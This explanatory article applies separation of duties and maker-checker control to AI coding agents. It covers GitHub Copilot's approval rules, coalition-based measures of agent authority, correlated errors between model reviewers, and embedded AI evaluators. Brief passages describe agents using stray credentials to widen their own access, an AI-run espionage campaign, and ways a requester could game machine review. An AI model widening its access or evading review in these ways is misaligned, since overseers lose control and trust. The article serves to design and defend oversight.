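# Separation of duties and independent approval for AI agents, their tools and developer workstations

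## Maker-checker control and what changes when an AI agent does the work

Separation of duties is a rule that no party can complete a sensitive task alone. Banks have long applied it to payments as maker-checker control, in which one person, the maker, prepares a payment and another, the checker, must approve it before any money moves. Organisations now also apply it to AI agents, which are language models running in software that lets them take actions such as running commands or changing records.

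Suppose a company owes a supplier $7,000. One clerk enters the amount and the account number into the bank's system, but the bank doesn't send the money until a second clerk has compared the entry with the invoice and released the payment. If the first clerk entered $70,000, or a cousin's account number instead of the supplier's, the second has a chance to notice. The first clerk knows this, which may deter as much fraud as the check catches.

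This arrangement fails if the clerks agree to split the money or if both make the same mistake. In 2020 Citibank meant to pay $7.8 million in interest to the lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon but wired them roughly $900 million, as Wertman recounts in *One wire transfer typo cost Citibank $500 million*. The error was more than a typo. The easiest way to pay the interest was to enter it as a full payoff of the loan and divert the principal to an internal account. But the bank's software sent every payment out as an external wire by default, according to the law firm Cadwalader's memo *When Six Eyes Just Aren't Enough*. To keep the principal inside the bank, staff had to tick three boxes and enter the internal account's number beside them. According to the court, as quoted in JD Supra's *Too Complex to Succeed*, a maker entered the payment, a checker verified it and a senior approver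 signed it off, all wrongly believing that setting one of the fields was enough.

Some lenders agreed to return about $385 million. Others kept more than $500 million, and a district court sided with them in February 2021. An appeals court vacated that ruling in September 2022, according to Choate's *Federal Appeals Court Rules Citibank Entitled to Recover $500M Erroneous Payment*. Citibank had used one more reviewer than maker-checker control requires, but a fourth person who had learned the software the same way would probably have approved the payment too.

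### Separation of duties and its neighbours

The standard modern wording comes from SP 800-53, the catalogue of security controls published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its entry on separation of duties requires an organisation to document which duties need separating and to set access permissions that enforce the separation. The stated aim is to reduce the risk of "malevolent activity without collusion", so the control is not designed to stop people who collude. NIST also tells organisations to consider all their systems together, because one person may be able to do half of a task in one system and the other half in another.

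Least privilege is a different rule, which gives each user, or each program acting for a user, only the access their assigned tasks need. If a small firm gives one bookkeeper the whole job of paying suppliers, she needs both the entry screen and the release button, so giving her both satisfies least privilege but breaks separation of duties. A firm can also split entry and release between two clerks but violate least privilege by letting both read the payroll, which their tasks don't require.

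Under the two-person rule, two people perform the same step together. The usual example is missile launch. In a Minuteman control centre, the two key slots are too far apart for one person to reach both, the two officers must turn their keys at the same moment, and a crew in another centre must do the same before anything launches. The officers confirm that the order is authentic, but it is not their job to judge whether it is sane. A maker and a checker, by contrast, do different things at different times, and the checker judges the finished work.

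NIST calls the computer version of maker-checker control dual authorization, or two-person control. Under it, a privileged command runs only after two authorised people have approved it. NIST suggests rotating the people who hold this duty to make collusion harder. It also tells organisations to weigh the danger of waiting for a second approval when public safety depends on an immediate response.

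The prospect of an audit may discourage fraud, but by the time an auditor finds a fraud in the log, the money has gone. Audit duties also need to be separated from other duties. NIST wants the staff who administer access not to administer audit as well, since one person with both jobs could grant himself a permission, use it and then alter the log.

### From Clark and Wilson to rules about a single invoice

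David Clark and David Wilson formalized separation of duties in 1987, in a comparison of military and commercial security. Military models of the time were chiefly about keeping secrets. Clark and Wilson wanted a model for businesses, where the main concern is that somebody will alter the accounts.

In their model, users can access important data only through certified programs, each of which takes the data from one consistent state to another. The system keeps a list in which each entry names a user, a program, and the data items on which that user may run it, and it rejects any combination not on the list. Whoever certifies a program and writes its entries on the list may not run it. Every program must log enough for someone to reconstruct what it did.

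The model left open how strictly to separate people's duties. *Some Conundrums Concerning Separation of Duty*, a 1990 conference paper by Nash and Poland, examines this choice using an invoice that passes through three steps. Someone records its arrival, someone verifies that the goods came at the agreed price, and someone authorises payment. The company in the example employs data entry clerks, purchasing officers and supervisors.

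Static separation ties each step to one job for good. Only clerks record, only officers verify, only supervisors authorise, and nobody may hold two of these roles. Nash and Poland observed that real offices do not work like this. An idle purchasing officer helps to enter a backlog of invoices, and a supervisor verifies a complicated one. What never happens is that the same officer verifies an invoice that he entered himself. Dynamic separation captures this. In their version, a person may perform a step on an item if two conditions hold:

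- the person has authority for that type of step on that item;
- the person has performed no other step on the same item.

In their implementation, every invoice carries a label with one slot for each type of step. The slot marks the step as "not permitted" or "not yet executed", or identifies the person who did it. Before each step, the system confirms that the user may perform it, that the invoice allows it, and that the user's identity appears in no other slot. If someone later changes the invoice in a way that undermines an earlier check, the system can reset that slot so that somebody has to do the check again, which ties each approval to a particular version of the invoice.

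The comparison is between individuals. Nash and Poland criticised an earlier scheme that compared job roles, because it let an officer who had permission to enter and verify invoices do both for the same one.

They also accounted for absences such as lunch breaks, when the only authorised person present may have already handled the invoice. If the rules then stop work, people borrow each other's passwords. The proposed remedy lets a second person redo the earlier step and take over responsibility for it, leaving the first person free to do the step that only he may perform.

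The RGL250 was a sealed hand-held device that produced an eight-digit code to authenticate a payment instruction, and several thousand were in use. One officer from a Green team and one from a Yellow team had to approve each instruction. To make collusion harder, a manager activated only one or two officers from each team per day. The clerk who typed in the payment did not log in. Auditors accepted this because the named officers were responsible for checking everything they approved, including what the clerk had typed.

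NIST's controls still stand much as a reader of Clark and Wilson would expect. NIST's *Public Comments on SP 800-53 Controls* (2016), a page that the agency has kept updating, gives the changes in the release of August 2025, and they leave the entries on separation of duties, least privilege and dual authorization alone. The wording does matter for what follows. Least privilege explicitly extends to processes acting on behalf of users, which takes in an AI agent without strain. Dual authorization calls for two authorised *individuals*. NIST plans versions of the catalogue adapted to single agents and to groups of agents. As of 20 October 2026, the project's page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, offered an outline for predictive AI and no finished text for agents. ("Super intelligence" is the term that a September 2026 executive order requires US agencies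 to use for AI.)

### Agents, tools, MCP servers and workstations

A language model by itself only produces text. A developer turns it into an agent by putting it inside a program that acts on that text. The program sends the model a task and a list of tools, which are operations the model can request, such as reading a file, running a command, searching a database or sending an email. The model replies with a request to use one of them. The program carries out the request and sends back the result, and the model produces its next request. A long task can take hundreds of rounds.

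Many tools come from outside the agent's own program. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting the two. A company might set up an MCP server for its invoice system, with one tool that looks up an invoice and another that drafts a payment. Any agent that supports the protocol can then use both tools, if the company lets it connect.

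Companies have long automated office work with scripts. A script's steps are fixed in advance, so a reviewer can read them before anyone runs it. Agents gather information as they work and act on what they find. Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* connects this difference to least privilege, because it is hard to grant exactly the access a task needs when its steps aren't known in advance. The difference also means that approving an agent is not the same as approving what it will do.

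Software developers often run agents on their workstations, the computers where they write and run code. These computers usually store the credentials, such as passwords and access keys, that give access to the company's other systems.

Suppose a developer named Ana wants an agent to help maintain the invoice system. Her company has four things to approve. It approves the agent itself for this kind of work. It approves the tools the agent may use to read the code, run tests and look up invoices. If the agent asks to change a live record while it works, someone approves or refuses that one action. The company also approves the machine, including its software, settings and any credentials stored on it.

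An agent should be able to act only through a tool that the company has granted, and the company should grant tools only to agents it has approved. In Clark and Wilson's terms, the tool grant specifies the user and the program, and the action approval specifies the data item. All of these approvals depend on the security of the machine. If an administrator's password for the live database is in a file on Ana's workstation, and the agent can run commands there, it may reach the database without a tool grant or action approval. NIST's August 2026 blog post, *Back to the Future*, argues for giving agents a proper identity. According to a Japanese news report on the post, @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊*, NIST warned that agents may find credentials left in their surroundings and use them to widen their own access.

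### Three facts that strain the old rule

The first is that an agent often acts with its user's permissions. On a workstation this happens by default, because programs that Ana starts normally run under her account. A dynamic rule compares identities, so it can't distinguish Ana from her agent. Suppose Ana is also authorized to release payments that her colleague Ben enters. An agent running under her account can then release Ben's payment. The system finds two different names, Ben and Ana, and allows the payment, though no person has checked it. The rule can also block a payment that a person has checked. If the agent drafts a payment and Ana reads it carefully, the system refuses to let her release it, because it records the draft under her name.

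A later audit may not establish whether the employee or the agent acted. When an agent uses an employee's credentials, the log may show only that the employee's account acted. FedScoop's opinion article *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* describes this gap. NIST's answer is to treat every agent as a separate identity, traceable to whoever launched it. This is one of ten design tenets NIST published on 27 October 2026, which Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises. NIST concedes that current standards and technology do not meet all ten. In its February 2026 concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, NIST was still asking industry whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last only for one task.

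Agents can also act faster than people can review their actions. Suppose a careful reviewer needs two minutes for each action and an agent takes one action every ten seconds. The reviewer can check 30 actions an hour but the agent takes 360, so reviewing all of them requires twelve reviewers. With only one reviewer, either eleven in twelve actions go unread or the agent has to wait. A reviewer who tries to keep up may start approving actions without thinking. Payments rarely posed this problem because clerks typed them about as fast as other clerks could read them.

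Kovalsky's *The First Federal Guidance on AI Agents Is Here* describes an espionage campaign that the AI company Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. A Chinese state-sponsored group had an AI coding agent attack roughly 30 targets, and people stepped in at only a handful of points. Moving through a victim's network took a fraction of the days a skilled attacker would normally need. Kovalsky works for a security vendor and has products to sell, but his explanation of why existing defences miss such activity is plausible. An agent typically logs in once and then acts for the rest of the session, while checks during the session look for changes in human behaviour, such as a new location.

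Finally, an agent can be copied. One command can start fifty more instances of an agent, whereas training another purchasing officer takes months. Some existing limits work only if such copying is impossible. SP 800-53 includes a control that caps how many sessions one account may have open at once, but NIST notes that it does not cover a single user working through several accounts. Fifty copies with an account each would therefore stay under the cap. Giving every agent a separate identity solves the problem of borrowed credentials, but it also lets two copies count as two people under a rule that only compares identities. One could join the Green team and the other the Yellow. A copy that approves another copy's payment is a second party in name only, and it is likely to misread the payment screen in the same way. Even three different people at Citibank made the same misreading.

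## Who counts as a second party

If one copy of an agent prepares a payment and another copy releases it, the bank's log shows two accounts. Someone reading the log would probably reason that two accounts approved, so two parties agreed. That conclusion needs four premises:

1. Only its owner used each account.
2. Neither owner controlled the other's decision.
3. The action could not have gone ahead without both of them.
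4. Both approved the same version of the work, which software can ensure by cancelling an approval when the work changes.

Suppose Ana asks an agent to change the code that looks up suppliers' account numbers. The agent writes the code under its own account, and Ana reads and approves it. The system would have rejected the change without her approval. Every premise holds except the one about control. Ana chose the task, wrote the instructions and could send the work back until it suited her. If she wanted to divert some payments to her cousin, no other person could have stopped her. The agent might refuse a plainly fraudulent request, but she could then add the code to its draft herself.

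Ana may still notice that the agent dropped a digit, just as a bank's second clerk may notice a typing error. But the second clerk can also notice that the first clerk is paying a relative, and nobody here checks Ana for that kind of dishonesty. She counts as a second party for catching the agent's mistakes, but she and the agent are one party when the risk is her own bad judgement or dishonesty.

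Ana's review of the agent's code doesn't count as approval by a second party, because nobody else has approved what she asked for. This is true even though the agent makes hundreds of choices she never considered, so the finished code may be almost entirely new to her. That is a good reason for her to read it carefully.

Ana could have a second agent review the first one's code. Each agent has its own account, and the reviewer may well catch mistakes. But Ana wrote both agents' instructions, and if the reviewer objects, she can reword its instructions or ask again.

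Many agents can also start a sub-agent and hand it part of a job. The parent writes the sub-agent's instructions, so it controls the sub-agent much as Ana controls the parent. If both have the same permissions, the parent could have done the work alone, and the extra name in the log shows only that the work was divided.

The premise about account owners fails when an agent uses a person's account. Charlie Labs, which makes a coding agent, warns its customers that GitHub, where many companies keep their code, cannot detect this. Charlie Labs advises companies to require approval from a team made up only of people, and to protect those people's credentials.

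### GitHub's rules for Copilot

GitHub has had to decide which approvals count. Its AI assistant, Copilot, includes an agent that writes code and a separate reviewer that comments on it. A developer or an agent proposes a change by opening a pull request, other people review it, and someone then merges it into the main code. The administrators of a project's code repository can require a certain number of approvals before anyone merges.

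Even before AI agents, users could meet an approval requirement with their own automation. GitHub Actions, for example, runs automated jobs, called workflows, such as tests. To close this gap, GitHub (2022) added a setting that stops workflows from approving pull requests, but it left such approvals allowed by default to avoid breaking existing workflows.

GitHub was stricter with Copilot's agent. In 2025, according to GitHub's *Reviewing a pull request created by Copilot*, a developer who started a pull request by assigning a task to Copilot could not approve it, so someone else had to. Comparing accounts would not have prevented self-approval, because the pull request came from Copilot's account and the approval would have come from the developer's. GitHub therefore had to consider who had made the request. Copilot's reviewer could not give the approval either, because GitHub let it leave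 only comments, which did not count as approvals.

GitHub's Copilot coding agent cannot sign its changes cryptographically, so GitHub had disabled it in repositories that require a signature on every change. In November 2025 GitHub began letting administrators exempt the agent from selected sets of rules that still apply to people, as *Configure Copilot coding agent as a bypass actor for rulesets* (2025) explains. Each exemption covers a whole set, so an administrator who keeps the signature rule and the approval rule together may exempt the agent from both.

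GitHub later changed the rule to let Ana approve the pull request she asked for. Her approval records that she has read the code, but it does not count towards the required number, so Ben must still approve it. GitHub's current guidance, *Review output from Copilot*, keeps this rule. GitHub has since started to treat requesters as authors in searches too. When developers search for their own pull requests, the results now include those that Copilot opened on their behalf, according to GitHub's *Copilot-authored pull requests now included in author searches* (2026).

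Approval before a merge comes too late to prevent some harms, because workflows may already have run Copilot's new code to test it. These workflows can have permission to change the repository and access to secrets such as passwords. GitHub treats Copilot like an outside contributor, so by default a person must approve before the workflows run. In March 2026, GitHub began letting administrators skip this step to get test results sooner (*Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows*). GitHub warns that unreviewed code written by Copilot may then gain write access to the repository or reach its secrets. A company that skips the step has no second party approving the code before it first runs, even if one still approves the merge.

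Group conversations make it harder to establish who asked for a change. Developers can use Copilot from Microsoft Teams, a workplace chat program. In a direct message, Copilot acts with the user's own permissions. In a shared channel, any participant can contribute ideas, but only people with write access can set Copilot to work, and Copilot opens the pull request under its own identity. GitHub's *Integrating Copilot cloud agent with Teams* explains that GitHub attributes such a pull request to no person, so by default GitHub requires one more approval for it if the repository already requires at least one. In an example GitHub (2026) gave in August, a repository that normally requires two approvals requires three for such a pull request.

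The extra approval only partly makes up for the missing requester. Suppose a repository normally requires one approval, so this code needs two, and Ana and Ben steered the session together. GitHub's instructions for Teams do not bar participants from approving, so they might supply both approvals without anyone outside the conversation looking at the code.

On 1 September 2026 GitHub began to let Copilot's approval of a pull request count. Every Copilot review now includes an assessment of whether the pull request is ready, but this assessment does not count by itself. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, the feature is a public preview and is off by default. A company can keep it off everywhere or leave the choice to its organisations and repositories. Repository administrators choose which file paths Copilot may approve, so they could include documentation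 and exclude anything that handles payments. If someone adds new code after Copilot has approved, GitHub dismisses the approval, and the developer has to request another review.

GitHub's announcement of approvals and its instructions for using the reviewer do not state whether this approval can count on code that Copilot's own agent wrote. Five days before the change, GitHub extended full Copilot reviews to pull requests opened by the agent. Its guidance on the agent's output requires approval from "another reviewer" but does not specify that the reviewer must be a person.

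If the approval does count, a change might involve no second person in a repository that requires only one approval. Ana would ask for the change, and Copilot would write it and approve it. Copilot could also merge it with Agent Merge, a feature that, if the developer allows it, responds to reviewers' comments and completes the merge once the repository's conditions are met (Help Net Security, *GitHub Copilot app launches as desktop home for AI coding agents*, 2026). The approval might also add little, because by default the agent has Copilot's reviewer check its code before it finishes a pull request. The reviewer would then be approving code that the agent had already revised to satisfy it.

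GitHub administrators can require approvals from a named team when a pull request changes certain files, according to GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets*. If the team contains only people, Copilot cannot meet the requirement. Microsoft's training page *Enforce governance with GitHub controls* includes a sample check that blocks a merge until at least one human account has approved it. GitLab's feature request *Require additional approvals for merge requests with AI-authored commits* describes a customer that requires one approval for code written by people and wants two human approvals for code written by AI.

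### Counting who must act together

Rules like these differ in how many approvals they require, but an approval matters only if the action could not happen without it. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) bases a measure on this idea. It defines a principal as a person, account or program that can hold permissions and have actions attributed to it. For a given outcome, such as deleting a file, it looks for minimal sufficient coalitions, which are groups of principals that can produce the outcome together but not if any member drops out.

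Chen and colleagues give the example of a bank that may owe a client compensation. If the employee handling the case has no access to payments, no coalition can make the payment and the client gets nothing. If the employee can pay directly, the smallest coalition has one member. If the employee can only request a payment and a reviewer must approve it, the smallest coalition has two. Its size is the number of principals who must act together. Chen and colleagues average this number over all the outcomes a system can reach and call the result authority separation.

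By this measure, adding agents to a system does not necessarily add checks. If a new agent can do alone what an existing agent could already do alone, the smallest coalition stays the same size. Chen and colleagues call this authority replication. Separation occurs when the new agent's participation becomes necessary, so that the smallest coalition grows.

They applied the measure to three coding agents, OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and the open-source OpenCode, using a list of 599 outcomes. In the Codex mode that asks the user for approval, the system could reach 597 of them. The agent could bring about 318 alone and needed the user for the other 279, so the average was (318 × 1 + 279 × 2) / 597, or about 1.47. In Full Access mode, the agent could reach all 599 alone, and the average fell to 1. This mode added only two outcomes, and its main effect was to remove the user's approval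 from 279 others.

Sub-agents mostly duplicated the main agent's authority. Those that Codex started had the same powers as their parent. OpenCode's Explore sub-agent is meant for looking through code, but it could bring about on its own every one of the 537 outcomes that the main agent could. Starting fifty of these sub-agents would leave OpenCode's average at 1. Gemini's optional model reviewer did separate authority. In the default mode, it raised the average from 1.86 to 2.84, while the system could still reach the same 552 outcomes.

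The same method can compare the ways of approving Ana's change. Suppose the repository accepts new code only if one account submits it and a different account approves it. Ana gives all the agents their instructions, but the measure doesn't count that as participation. Chen and colleagues treat an agent in Full Access as acting alone, although somebody gave it the task. The last column of the table instead counts Ana and the agents she directs as a single party.

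| Arrangement | Smallest coalitions | Principals needed | Parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent writes, Ana approves | {agent, Ana} | 2 | 1 |
| Either of two agents writes, Ana approves | {agent 1, Ana} or {agent 2, Ana} | 2 | 1 |
| Agent 1 writes, agent 2 and Ana must both approve | {agent 1, agent 2, Ana} | 3 | 1 |
| An agent writes, Ben must approve | {agent, Ben} | 2 | 2 |

A second agent that can only write code duplicates the first, so the number of principals stays at two. If its approval is required, the number rises to three. By this count, Ana with two agents is better protected than Ana with one agent and Ben. That ranking may be right if the company is worried about a bug in the agent's code, because two reviewers have to miss it, but only Ben's approval helps against what Ana might do. A company worried about both could require approval from agent 2 and Ben, which takes three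 principals from two parties.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they count every reviewer as a separate principal, however dependent or careless. Codex averages 1.47 whether a model or the user reviews the agent's requests. That model could cause 134 of the outcomes by itself, so for those it was more a second maker than a checker. Their averages are upper limits, because an outcome may need fewer principals than they calculated if they overlooked a route to it. Approval on one route does not stop an agent that can take another.

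### Can a machine be the checker?

Requiring Ben's approval takes up his time, and many companies are short of reviewers. In a survey of 200 senior security and technology leaders by the security company ArmorCode, 40% said their biggest problem in software security was the backlog of AI-written code that people still have to review, according to Help Net Security's *GitHub scans the code your pull request never touched* (2026). @IT's *AIが書いたコード「問題なさそう」こそ本当は危ない GitHubが警告する“地雷”の正体* (2026), an article on GitHub's guide to reviewing agents' code, reports that Copilot's reviewer had handled more than 60 million reviews by May 2026, a tenfold increase in less than a year, and that the number of pull requests was still growing faster than reviewers could read them.

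Machine review is fast and cheap. Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (2026) gives GitHub's figures for three settings. The cheapest took a median of about four minutes and $0.19 per review, and caught an estimated 57% of issues. The most thorough took 12 minutes and $7.90, and caught an estimated 67%. The estimated miss rate, the share of faults a checker lets through, was therefore between about 33% and 43%. GitHub tested the thorough setting only on internal code, so the settings may differ by more or less than these numbers suggest. There is no figure for people reviewing the same code, and a human reviewer's performance might decline over a day of many pull requests.

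Separate runs of the same model can find different bugs, as Help Net Security notes, so machine review is not fully consistent, even though a model doesn't tire or do favours for friends. If Ana can request as many reviews as she likes, each extra run gives faulty code another chance of approval. Suppose each run has a one in three chance of missing a particular fault and approving the code, independently of the other runs. The chance that at least one of three runs approves is then 1 − (2/3)³, or about 70%, compared with 33% for a single run.

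The first objection to counting a model as the second party is that it can't be held accountable. Auditors accepted the two-officer system for authenticating payments because named officers answered for what they approved, and NIST's dual authorization control still calls for two individuals. A model can't lose its job or explain itself to a court. The administrator who switched on machine approval can reasonably answer for the choice of files and for the miss rate the company has accepted, but has never seen Ana's change. That may be enough when the worst outcome is a mistake in the documentation, but it seems too little when the code decides where money goes.

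Common ownership doesn't disqualify the reviewer, though critics can also point out that GitHub supplies both the agent that writes the code and the reviewer that approves it, and that the two may share blind spots. Ana and Ben share an employer too, and separation of duties has never required the maker and the checker to work for different companies. It does require that Ana can't decide what the checker looks for. Copilot is weak on this point because GitHub has the reviewer read a repository's review instructions from the proposed version of the code, so whoever proposes a change can also alter the instructions for reviewing it. GitHub does this so that developers can test new instructions before merging them. Administrators should be able to close this gap by leaving the instruction files off the list of paths that Copilot may approve.

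Ben also knows things that aren't in the repository. In the May 2026 guide, as @IT reports, GitHub pointed out that coding agents don't know a system's past incidents or its unwritten operating limits. It recommended using automated review to filter changes before human review, not to replace it. Four months later it let administrators replace human review with automated review. The two positions are compatible if administrators use machine approval only where that missing knowledge matters little. When Ben approves a change, a second employee has also read the code, so someone at the company still understands it if Ana leaves. Machine approval loses this benefit, and miss rates don't measure the loss.

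A machine can reasonably count as the second party on low-risk files if someone other than Ana controls its instructions, she can't keep asking until it approves, and a named person answers for what it misses. For the code that looks up suppliers' account numbers, the company should still require Ben's approval.

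## What makes a reviewer independent

Ben is a second party on the code that looks up suppliers' account numbers, because Ana doesn't control his decision, but he may still be a poor check on her. If Ana's manager can overrule him with a click, his refusal won't reliably stop the change. If Ana writes his annual appraisal, he could lose a promotion by refusing. He may see only her summary of the change and the test results she picked. And if she taught him how the system works, he has probably learnt her misunderstandings too.

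Each of these problems is a lack of a different kind of independence:

- authority: whether the reviewer can refuse, and whether the refusal holds;
- incentive: whether the people who pay or promote the reviewer want an approval;
- information: whether the reviewer sees evidence that the maker did not select;
- error: whether the reviewer fails on different cases from the maker, or from another reviewer.

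A reviewer can have some of these and lack the rest. Citibank's checker and senior approver could presumably have refused the Revlon payment, and they had no obvious reason to want it sent. But they lacked independence of error because they shared the maker's false belief about the payment screen. A model that reviews code has no salary or career, so the incentives that matter are those of whoever configures it. A team with a release date, for example, may be tempted to loosen the model's instructions.

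### How often two checkers miss the same fault

Suppose the company requires approval from both Ben and agent 2, the agent that reviews Ana's code. A fault gets through only if both miss it. If agent 2 misses a share p of faults and Ben misses a share q, the share that both miss is

joint miss rate = pq + r√(p(1−p)q(1−q))

Here r is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 when agent 2 missing a fault doesn't change the chance that Ben misses it too, and 1 when they miss exactly the same faults.

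The formula follows from the definition of correlation. If each miss is scored as 1 and each catch as 0, Agent 2's scores have mean p and standard deviation √(p(1−p)), and Ben's have mean q and standard deviation √(q(1−q)). The covariance of the scores is the joint miss rate minus pq. The correlation is that covariance divided by the product of the standard deviations, and solving for the joint miss rate gives the formula.

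If each checker misses 20% of faults, pq is 4% and the square root is 16%.

| Correlation r | Faults that both miss | Share of agent 2's misses that Ben also misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 60% |
| 1 | 20% | 100% |

At a correlation of 0.5, Ben still catches 80% of all faults but only 40% of those agent 2 has missed, which are the only ones the company needs him for. If he has no power to refuse, he in effect misses every fault, so the joint miss rate is agent 2's 20% whatever the correlation.

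A weaker reviewer can therefore be the better choice. Suppose the company could replace Ben with Carla, who misses only 10% of faults but whose misses have a correlation of 0.5 with agent 2's. She and agent 2 would both miss 2% + 0.5 × 12% = 8% of faults. Dev misses 30%, but his misses are independent of agent 2's, so he and agent 2 would both miss 6%.

Reviewers' misses are still correlated when the reviewers are kept apart, because some faults are hard for everyone. Suppose that 75 of 100 faults are obvious and 25 are subtle. Two reviewers who never confer each catch every obvious fault but miss a subtle one 80% of the time. Each then misses 20 of the 100 faults, as before, but they both miss the same 25 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 16, which gives a correlation of 0.75.

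The correlation can be misleading when the miss rates differ. If agent 2 misses 20% and Ben 5%, they can't jointly miss more than 5%, and the formula reaches that limit when r is about 0.46. At that point agent 2 misses everything Ben misses and adds nothing to his review, even though the correlation looks moderate.

All these rates are also averages over a mix of faults. They may be adequate for honest mistakes, but someone trying to get a harmful change past both reviewers will look for the kind of fault that both tend to miss.

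### Shared errors between language models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistake. It used the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from Helm, a public leaderboard, and those of 349 models to 12,032 questions from another leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face. For each pair of models, it counted how often both picked the same wrong answer on the questions they both got wrong.

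Every Helm question has three wrong answers, so two models that both got a question wrong would agree a third of the time if they picked among those answers at random. They agreed 60% of the time on average. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, the average was 42%, compared with about 13% for random picking. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong, though neither company had publicly stated any connection between the models.

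Buying the second model from another company helps only a little. After allowing for the models' accuracy and other features, Kim and colleagues found that two models from the same company agreed on their errors more often than two from different companies, by about 2 percentage points on Helm and about 7 on the Hugging Face questions. The more accurate the models were, the more their errors coincided, even between companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Kim and colleagues say that paper's measure adjusts for accuracy and uses the probability each model gave to every option.

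These agreement rates cover only questions that both models get wrong. They are not values of r, because they leave out how often that happens, but they do affect how many errors a checker misses. Suppose a model checks answers by working out its own and approving any that match. If it is wrong on half the questions that the maker gets wrong, and gives the same wrong answer as the maker on 60% of that half, it approves 30% of the maker's wrong answers. If the models' wrong answers on Helm were random, it would approve about 17%. When Kim and colleagues had some models grade others in this way, each grader overrated the models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company.

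A third dataset comes closer to measuring r. Twenty models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and the researchers compared a sample of these ratings with their own. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the deviations from the human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65. Human error may explain some of this correlation, because if a person misjudged a résumé, every model that judged it correctly would deviate from the human rating in the same direction.

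The multiple-choice figures should also be discounted somewhat, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. People would probably also agree on wrong answers more often than chance, but Kim and colleagues had no human group for comparison. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and reviewing code differs from answering multiple-choice questions. These figures don't justify using 0.6 in the formula for two code reviewers, but a company that assumes a correlation of zero is almost certainly overrating its second model. Even with correlated errors, better models may together let fewer faults through because each makes fewer errors.

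Ana may not get a different reviewer by giving the same model a different prompt. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work on code generation which found that a model's outputs stayed similar despite changes to the prompt or to the settings that control randomness.

### Double checks by people

Children's hospitals have long required a second nurse to check certain medicines before the first nurse gives them. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2020) had observers watch 298 nurses give 5,140 doses on nine wards of one such hospital. The observers recorded whether the second nurse had worked independently or had first heard something from the first nurse that might influence the check, which the researchers call priming. A reviewer who did not know how the nurses had checked each dose then looked for errors by comparing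 it with the patient's records.

Hospital policy required a double check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses almost always did one, but only 36 checks (1%) were independent, while 92.5% were primed. Across all 3,563 doses, Westbrook and colleagues found no significant link between double-checking and errors. The odds of an error were 11% lower with a double check, but the confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 21% higher, so a useful benefit remains possible. The 36 independent checks were too few to establish how well such checks work.

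The results were better where policy left the choice to the nurses. They double-checked 416 of those 1,577 doses, and the odds of an error were 29% lower for the doses they checked. A nurse who asks for help may already have a doubt, which gives the colleague something to look for. But nurses who choose to double-check may also be more careful, and it's hard to separate the two explanations in an observational study. Each check took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours for every thousand doses.

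Other hospital evidence is consistent with this but inconclusive. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* describes 29 errors that nurses could have caught at the double check. All 29 reached the simulated patient, including 14 where the nurses had checked the step that was wrong. According to *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units*, a systematic review found too little evidence that double checks lead to fewer errors than single checks. Most of the studies the review compared had not established whether the checks were independent.

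As a remedy, *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, another systematic review, recommends that the second nurse compare the prepared dose with the original order before looking at the first nurse's working. Ben could review Ana's change in the same way, reading the request and the code and deciding what the code does before he opens the explanation that the agent wrote for him. Agents write fluent explanations, so if he reads one first, he is at least as likely as a nurse to see what he has been told to expect. Reviewing in this order takes more of his time, and a company could reasonably ask for it only on code where a missed fault would be expensive.

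Nurses and their colleagues both want the patient to get the right dose, but a second person may do less good when both people stand to gain from breaking the rules. *Do two bribe less than one?* (Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch, 2019) tested the four-eyes principle, which requires two people to make a decision together, on the briber's side of an experimental bribery game. The requirement had no effect when participants played once, but it reduced bribes when they played repeatedly. Two people on the same side of a deal can persuade each other to accept it as well as to reject it. The experiment has little bearing on Ben, who gains nothing if Ana diverts a payment to her cousin. It is more relevant to a company that pays them both a bonus for releasing on time.

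### Outside evaluators inside AI companies

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside researchers work inside the companies and assess the risks of their models. The company still decides whether to train or release a model, so these evaluators can't refuse anything as Ben can. Their influence comes mainly from what they publish, so a company that can block publication has much the same power over them as a manager who can overrule Ben has over him.

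On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had given six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, office space, company computers and access to internal tools comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic's staff may share information with the METR employees as they would with a colleague working on the same risks, except for customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of the models.

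OpenAI followed on 16 November with four assessors. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) describes their tasks. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months to examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for results. Transluce will judge the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, an arrangement that Mowshowitz thinks looks a lot like contract work.

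The right to publish varies a good deal, even within one company:

| Evaluator | Who decides on publication | What the company can keep out |
|---|---|---|
| SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, at Anthropic | Anthropic must approve | Anything, by withholding approval |
| METR at Anthropic | METR | Material in narrow categories fixed in advance |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Apollo, after OpenAI's redactions | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion |
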